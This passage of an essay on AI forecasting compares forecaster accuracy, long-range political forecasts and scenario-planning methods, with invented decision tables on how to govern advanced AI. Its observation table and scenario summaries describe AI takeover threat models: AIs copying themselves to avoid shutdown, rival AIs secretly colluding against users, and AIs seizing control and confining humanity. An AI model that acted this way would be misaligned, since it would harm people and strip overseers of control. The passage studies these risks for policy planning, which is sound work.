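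Across all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress fast. If so, the AI experts' better forecasts are weaker evidence that they understood AI's progress.

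Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Such questions favor forecasters who expect continuity, so they are a poor test of causal models in which AI eventually breaks with past trends.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of long-term risk. Most of the resolved questions had little to do with how AI might cause a catastrophe, so people with very different views on that could answer them equally well. The finding therefore doesn't mean that the worried and unworried participants have equally good models of AI.

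### AI and the Millennium Prize problems

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Only one had been solved when LEAP, the monthly expert panel, was asked in 2025 whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems before the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the 277 experts who answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025 gave median probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60%. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 81% or more.

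If the median probability rises in a straight line between 2030 and 2040, it reaches 50% in mid-2038. But OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, a year after the survey. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. Even the experts who gave 50% for 2030, which put them in the top quarter, would have had reason to be surprised by two solutions so soon.

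The official score may look quite different. The question resolves to "yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution and, where people and AI worked together, most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. In Reynolds's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland noted that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

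On that reading, a solution published in September 2026 cannot count before September 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve to "no". Someone who gave "yes" a 0% chance because they thought AI would never do original mathematics would get a perfect score. The 2030 question should be a better test. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, where "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0. If the answer for 2030 is "yes", the median expert's Brier score will be 0.64 and Mayland's 0.36.

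Forecasters' written explanations are more useful than their scores for comparing causal models. Many people with low forecasts thought that the current kind of AI could not produce deep new ideas and that doing so would require an entirely new design. The 2026 results are strong evidence against that model. Others gave low forecasts for 2027 and 2030 because of the two-year rule, and the 2026 results are not evidence against that rule.

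These results don't favour either side of the debate about catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave such a success by 2030 a higher probability than the median concerned participant did. The sceptics therefore did better on this question, although the less worried group in the tournament did worse on AI progress.

### Political forecasts after 25 years

Longer track records are rare. Open Philanthropy observes that many old long-range forecasts are too imprecise to check. An exception is a set of predictions that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored them after the last 25-year period ended in 2022.

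Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the probability that each country would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The "base rate" column shows the score for a rule that always gives the true frequency of such events in the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

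| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Other forecasters | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Forecasts about both nuclear weapons and borders became less accurate as the horizon lengthened, but the error grew about 2.5 times as fast for borders. Expertise improved only the nuclear forecasts. The subject could matter more than the horizon. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up, measured how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Specialists scored 0.97 on nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, while forecasts of borders five years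 ahead scored 0.86.

A likely reason is that the specialists could see the early steps towards a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might reproduce most of the specialists' forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, and whether alliances could reassure it or sanctions, military strikes or aid could make it stop. Border changes may have no comparable early signs, or political scientists may not know them yet.

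This is encouraging for long-range forecasting in general, but only slightly encouraging for forecasts about AI. The samples were small, participants spent about a minute on each country, and Tetlock deliberately chose things that change slowly. AI is changing quickly, and nobody has observed a complete AI takeover.

The 1997 group also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. These are the average probabilities:

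| Period | Nuclear weapons specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better score. But the two groups' forecasts for 2047 and 2097 are almost the same, so the score doesn't help us choose between those forecasts. The evidence was also weak, because 25 years without nuclear war was only about 1.09 times (0.89/0.82) as likely on the specialists' forecast as on the other group's. A single nuclear attack before 2007 would have put the specialists behind.

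Forecasters' beliefs about causes did matter for the distant dates. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities of nuclear use within 100 years than those who thought it was robust (correlation 0.77).

### Why good early forecasts may settle little

Forecasts in the nuclear case differed early and converged later, but forecasts from different causal models of AI can agree early and diverge later. Suppose that in one model human institutions keep control of AI, and in another competition erodes that control. The first model gives an 80% probability that people will still be able to shut down a widely used class of AI systems in 2100, and the second gives 10%. A forecaster who weights the two models equally starts at 45%.

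The models also make ten predictions about AI capabilities in 2030, such as benchmark scores. The institutions model gives each a 60% chance, the competition model gives each 65%, and the ten are independent. All these numbers are invented. Bayes' rule gives the new odds on the competition model:

new odds = old odds × P(results | competition) / P(results | institutions)

If seven of the ten predictions come true, the ratio on the right is:

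(0.65/0.60)⁷ × (0.35/0.40)³ = 1.17

The models' Brier scores are almost equal, at 0.21 and 0.22. The weight on the competition model rises from 50% to 54%, and the forecast for 2100 falls only from 45% to 42%.

Now replace one of the seven successful predictions with a question about control. After a serious AI accident, will a major government order the withdrawal of a widely used AI system, and will companies obey? The institutions model gives this a 70% chance and the competition model 20%. Assuming that such an accident happens before 2030, the results could be:

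| Results by 2030 | Weight on the competition model | Probability that people can shut AI down in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 45% |
| Seven of ten capability predictions come true | 54% | 42% |
| Six of nine come true, and the withdrawal succeeds | 24% | 63% |
| Six of nine come true, and no withdrawal succeeds | 74% | 28% |

On average, the withdrawal question provides as much evidence for choosing between the models as about a hundred capability questions. A hundred real benchmark results would provide less, because they tend to rise together.

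The example works only if the models' predictions differ by 2030. Someone who expects competition to erode control only after AI does most human work might also give a successful withdrawal a 70% chance. We would then learn nothing about that version of the model from the answer, and there will be no answer unless a serious accident happens.

Breaking a forecast into steps can also reveal a disagreement between people who give the same overall probability. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both give an 18% chance that North Korea will have nuclear weapons in ten years. The first thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb. The second thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving but, if it does, only a 20% chance of getting the bomb. The regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so both people would get the same score. Scoring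 each step separately would have shown that the second person was more accurate about the regime's survival and the first about its weapons.

### Early observations that separate the models

The tournament's 2030 questions include whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would strongly favour the experts' view of AI progress. It would be much weaker evidence about what AGI will do. Other observations bear more directly on the arguments about control:

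| Observation by 2030 | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| AI solves more famous mathematics problems | Pace of capability |
| Most experts agree that AGI exists | Pace of capability |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | Whether AI could escape control, but not whether it would try |
| AI systems in ordinary use repeatedly seek power that nobody asked them to seek | Whether alignment training carries over to new situations |
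| AI systems from rival companies secretly cooperate against their users | Whether AIs can coordinate well enough to take control |
| Firms that drop human oversight take business from firms that keep it | Whether competition erodes human control |
| The United States and China accept inspections of each other's AI projects | Whether governments can restrain competition |

Some events would change a forecast without testing its causal model. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that a long war between major powers by 2030 would greatly change the concerned group's estimates, perhaps because governments at war would invest more in AI. Such a war would make the future more dangerous under several models, so it might not help anyone choose between them.

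Even the observations about control can fit more than one model after the fact. If firms that drop oversight win customers, someone who believes in strong institutions could say that regulators haven't had time to act. Tetlock and colleagues therefore propose that people on each side state in advance how much a given result would change their minds. For oversight, forecasters could choose an industry, agree on how to measure human review, and record their probabilities before the 2030 market figures come out.

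## What scenario exercises can do when probabilities disagree

Scenario exercises are meant for decisions about AI that governments have to make before anyone can find out whose forecast is right. Suppose a minister must decide this year whether to put the most advanced AI under a single national project. One adviser thinks there is a 20% chance that competition will cause humans to lose control of the future, another thinks the chance is 70%, and neither can show that the other is wrong.

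Unlike a forecast, a scenario doesn't need a probability. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios and does not assess how likely they are. In two of them, AI progress slows after 2028. A real slowdown would not make those two successful predictions, but officials can use them now to check whether a plan for retraining workers or defending hospitals from hackers would still work under those conditions.

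### Two factors, four stories

A common way to write scenarios is to choose two important and uncertain factors, take two extremes of each, and write a story for each of the four combinations. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) crosses the advance of AI with workforce readiness. Four stories are easy to remember, and crossing the factors makes planners consider awkward combinations, such as fast progress and an unprepared workforce.

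Two factors can't represent every mechanism that matters. If progress is fast and workers are well prepared, firms might keep those workers in charge of AI, or firms that hand decisions to AI might drive the others out of business. The first case could lead to a human-controlled future and the second to a competitive evolutionary one, but both belong in the same quarter of the diagram. A third factor, such as whether governments can restrain competition, would separate them, but it would also double the number of stories to eight.

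Five yes/no factors give 32 combinations and nine give 512, so planners with many factors have to discard most of them. For its first set of AI scenarios, the Government Office for Science combined five factors, removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, and had experts vote on the remaining 13. The experts chose the five they considered most diverse and informative.

*The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios with two endings each from the Centre for Future Generations, started from 25 factors. The think tank reduced these to nine by leaving out those it considered mainly causes or consequences of the rest. Choosing which to leave out already requires a causal model. For example, the think tank left out job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems are. An economist who expects new jobs to replace the old ones, however autonomous AI becomes, would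 have kept employment as a separate factor.

The Centre for Future Generations then excludes four kinds of combination, which reduces the 512 to 210. One exclusion covers every case in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, exist without large-scale misuse. The centre left this possibility out "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. That is a sensible way to choose what to prepare for, but a reader who counted the stories to judge how dangerous open-weight models are would overestimate the danger.

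Another exclusion is harder to defend. It rules out a full-scale AI race between the US and Chinese governments unless AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. But governments have raced to build rockets and nuclear weapons, even though these could not improve themselves.

### The RAND review

Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasting and scenario analysis for AGI in a 2026 report for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They trace much of the disagreement about AGI to three cruxes:

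- Capability: can developers reach AGI by training current kinds of AI on more data with more computing power, or do they need a fundamentally new approach?
- Diffusion: once AGI exists, how quickly will it change the economy?
- Takeoff: once AI matches people at key cognitive tasks, how quickly will it improve further?

If takeoff is fast and diffusion is slow, AI could become far more capable inside a few laboratories while the economy looks almost normal, so outsiders would have little warning. People can misjudge diffusion from their own experience. In a 2025 trial cited in the review, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, so the trial is better evidence about people's judgement than about how useful AI is today.

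All three cruxes concern how capable AI becomes and how fast things change. Two people could agree on all of them and still disagree about who will be in control in 2100 if one expects governments to coordinate and the other doesn't. The review is therefore more useful for questions about timing than about control.

Its main advice is to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI the same way. They recommend starting with measures that are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. Other policies make sense on only one timeline, such as strict near-term safety rules if AGI is close, or waiting to see what happens to jobs if it isn't.

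They also recommend choosing in advance some events that would prompt a government to reconsider its plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. They are wary of automatic responses, since AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy hasn't changed much.

Language models drafted most of the review's text. The lead researcher supplied outlines, and the human authors revised the drafts many times, correcting errors such as references to papers that did not exist and claims stated more confidently than the sources supported. The authors checked every citation and take responsibility for the result, so the use of language models is not a reason to dismiss the review. But language models learn from much the same published writing and may share its blind spots. The review is therefore a good guide to published positions but weak as an additional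 independent opinion.

### What recent scenario sets vary

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They score AI in each scenario on nine abilities, from language to handling physical objects, and add variants in which some abilities lag behind or move ahead.

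The two fastest scenarios from Hobbs and colleagues differ partly in their time-horizon assumption, which also has a large effect in the AI Futures Model. If the time horizon keeps doubling at its current pace, by mid-2030 AI can complete software tasks that take a person 24 days. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it can complete tasks that take a person more than a month. They mention ownership, regulation and public opinion as influences on the speed of progress, but do not build separate scenarios around them. None of their scenarios is about who controls the future.

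AI has already progressed beyond their slowest scenario, in which AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in 2025. Sarma and colleagues cite a time horizon of nearly five hours for a leading model that METR evaluated in December 2025, and the Government Office for Science reports 12 hours for February 2026. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level of capability than that scenario assumes.

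The Centre for Future Generations varies many more factors, including alignment, the number of leading developers, rivalry between the United States and China, and whether there is a treaty. Its "Take-off" scenario begins much like a competitive evolutionary future, but both of its endings depart from that pattern. Companies that adopt AI outpace those that don't, and by 2030 AI systems run whole organisations while human leaders approve their recommendations. In one ending, AI helps countries work together, and humanity pauses to decide what kind of future it wants. In the other, AI systems with conflicting goals avoid a war by building a single successor that pursues a compromise between them. AI then controls the future, and by 2196 the 220 million people left live in protected zones that they are not allowed to leave.

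The Government Office for Science comes closer in "Transformation Economy", where competition leads firms to hand over entire projects to AI. People still approve the most important decisions, but they overrule AI less and less often. The scenario runs to 2030, with a brief outlook to 2040, so it doesn't show whether anyone regains control.

| Scenario set | What it varies | What it holds fixed or leaves in the background | Competitive evolutionary future? |
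|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Speed of AI progress and which abilities lag | Ownership, governance and conflict | No |
| Centre for Future Generations | Progress, alignment, misuse, concentration, rivalry and treaties | Public backlash and job losses, which are not separate factors | It begins in one scenario, but no ending clearly describes a lasting one |
| Government Office for Science | Capability, access, security, adoption, jobs and cooperation | UK policy, so that officials can test their own | It begins in one scenario, which stops too early to show the outcome |

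The short time span may explain much of this gap, since competition could take decades to remove human influence. Stories about a future that nobody steers may also be harder to write, because they have no obvious main character. Planners who want to prepare for such a future will probably have to add it to their exercises deliberately.

### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out a more systematic way to use many possible futures in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). In robust decision making, planners look for a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of models, rather than the one that does best in the most likely model. The growth models with machine and human tasks are a simple example.

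1. List policies and decide what counts as failure. Suppose a government wants to pay everyone at least a tenth of average income, so it needs to raise 10% of national output. It considers a 20% tax on wages.
2. Run each policy through many models. A real exercise might use thousands of runs, but two are enough here. Machines do 95% of tasks and their input rises a thousandfold. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 in one run and 2 in the other.
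3. Find out where each policy fails. When tasks are complements, 98% of spending goes to human work, so the tax raises almost 20% of output. When they are easy substitutes, human work receives only 0.2% of spending, and the tax raises less than 0.1% of output.
4. Revise the policy and test it again. A 10% tax on all income, including income from machines, raises 10% of output in both runs.

The revised tax meets its target in both runs, even though their output forecasts are very different. But both runs assume the government can collect the tax. If competition between countries lets AI owners move their profits to wherever taxes are lowest, the revised tax could fail too. Planners would then have to add that mechanism and return to the second step.

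### Three policies under three kinds of future

The same approach can help with the minister's decision. Suppose the government could either centralise advanced AI in a single project, leave its development open to anyone, or let many developers work under inspection by officials who can order a system shut down. The table rates the result of each policy from 0 to 100 under each causal model. All the numbers are invented.

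| Policy | Human institutions hold | AIs take control | Competition decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralise | 40 | 20 | 90 |
| Leave open | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Inspect | 70 | 35 | 60 |

The columns describe the outcome under each model without a new policy, so a policy can still improve the result. If competition is the main danger, centralising development helps because it ends the race between developers. If human institutions would have remained effective anyway, centralising slows useful work and gives a small group the means to seize power. If AIs are likely to take control, a single project is easier to monitor, but one misaligned system could gain control of everything.

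A forecaster calculates a policy's expected value by multiplying each payoff by the probability of its column and adding the results. The minister can choose by minimax regret without probabilities. A policy's regret under a given model is the best payoff in that column minus the policy's own payoff. Centralising has regrets of 100 − 40 = 60, 35 − 20 = 15 and 90 − 90 = 0, so its largest regret is 60. The minister picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

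The next table gives expected values for three forecasters. Their probabilities are in the order of the columns above.

| Policy | Forecaster A (70%, 10%, 20%) | Forecaster B (40%, 35%, 25%) | Forecaster C (10%, 20%, 70%) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralise | 48 | 45.5 | **71** | 60 |
| Leave open | **73** | 46 | 19 | 80 |
| Inspect | 64.5 | **55.3** | 56 | **30** |

Leaving development open has the highest expected value under A, inspection under B, and centralising under C. Minimax regret selects inspection. Inspection also ranks second under both A and C, so it is a reasonable compromise between them. Under A, it scores 8.5 points below leaving development open, while centralising scores 25 below. Under C, inspection scores 15 points below centralising, while leaving development open scores 52 below.

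A policy can therefore remain the best choice even when the forecast changes substantially. If B keeps the probability of the AI-control model at 35%, inspection has the highest expected value as long as the probability of the competition model is between about 13% and 41%. As the competition model's probability rises across that range, the probability that human institutions hold falls from 52% to 24%.

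The minister could also try to improve the policy, for example by starting with light inspections and making them stricter only after certain warning signs. If this raised the payoff from 70 to 80 under the first model and from 60 to 70 under the third, the largest regret would fall from 30 to 20. But the warning signs have to appear in time, which they might not if AI improves rapidly inside a laboratory that outsiders can't observe.

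Centralising is a different kind of choice, because it is the best policy under one model and the worst under another. The Centre for Future Generations notes that a developer with a clear lead would have more time to work on alignment. But in "Silicon blackmail", one of the Centre's endings, a few dominant companies can threaten to withdraw AI services that Europe depends on. Whether to centralise therefore depends heavily on which model is right. It also depends on whether a government could undo the policy later, which a group that controls the most powerful AI might prevent.

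Better forecasts are still needed when a policy is robust. If B could find out which model was right before choosing, B's expected payoff would rise from 55.3 to 74.8.

### Whether scenarios only hide the probabilities

One objection is that planners who refuse to give probabilities still use them without disclosing them. The Centre for Future Generations decided against giving likelihoods, but it discarded combinations it considered implausible, which is a judgement about likelihood. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities either, but report that the experts they consulted expected capabilities in line with the two middle scenarios. A reader who sees four scenarios side by side may assume that each has a 25% chance, which nobody involved believes.

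Minimax regret has the same problem, but worse. Suppose someone adds a fourth model to the minister's table, in which spies use the inspectors' reports to steal every developer's most dangerous systems. Under this model, the payoffs are 80 for centralising, 50 for leaving development open and 5 for inspection. The largest regret for inspection rises to 75, so minimax regret now selects centralising, whose largest regret is still 60. The selection changes even if the new model has only a 1% chance of being right. For B, that 1% lowers the expected value of inspection by about half a point, and inspection remains the best choice. The most important decision in the exercise is now whether a model is likely enough to include, and minimax regret provides no rule for making it.

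The objection is right that nobody can avoid such judgements. The best reply is that planners can put them off until they know which ones matter. Instead of asking at the start how likely the spying model is, they can work out how likely it would have to be to change the decision. With t as its probability and B's other probabilities reduced in proportion, inspection beats centralising if:

55.25(1 − t) + 5t > 45.5(1 − t) + 80t

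This is true when t is below about 11.5%. Two advisers who put the risk at 1% and 5% would recommend the same policy if they shared B's other views. They would need to settle their disagreement only if one of them put the risk above that level.
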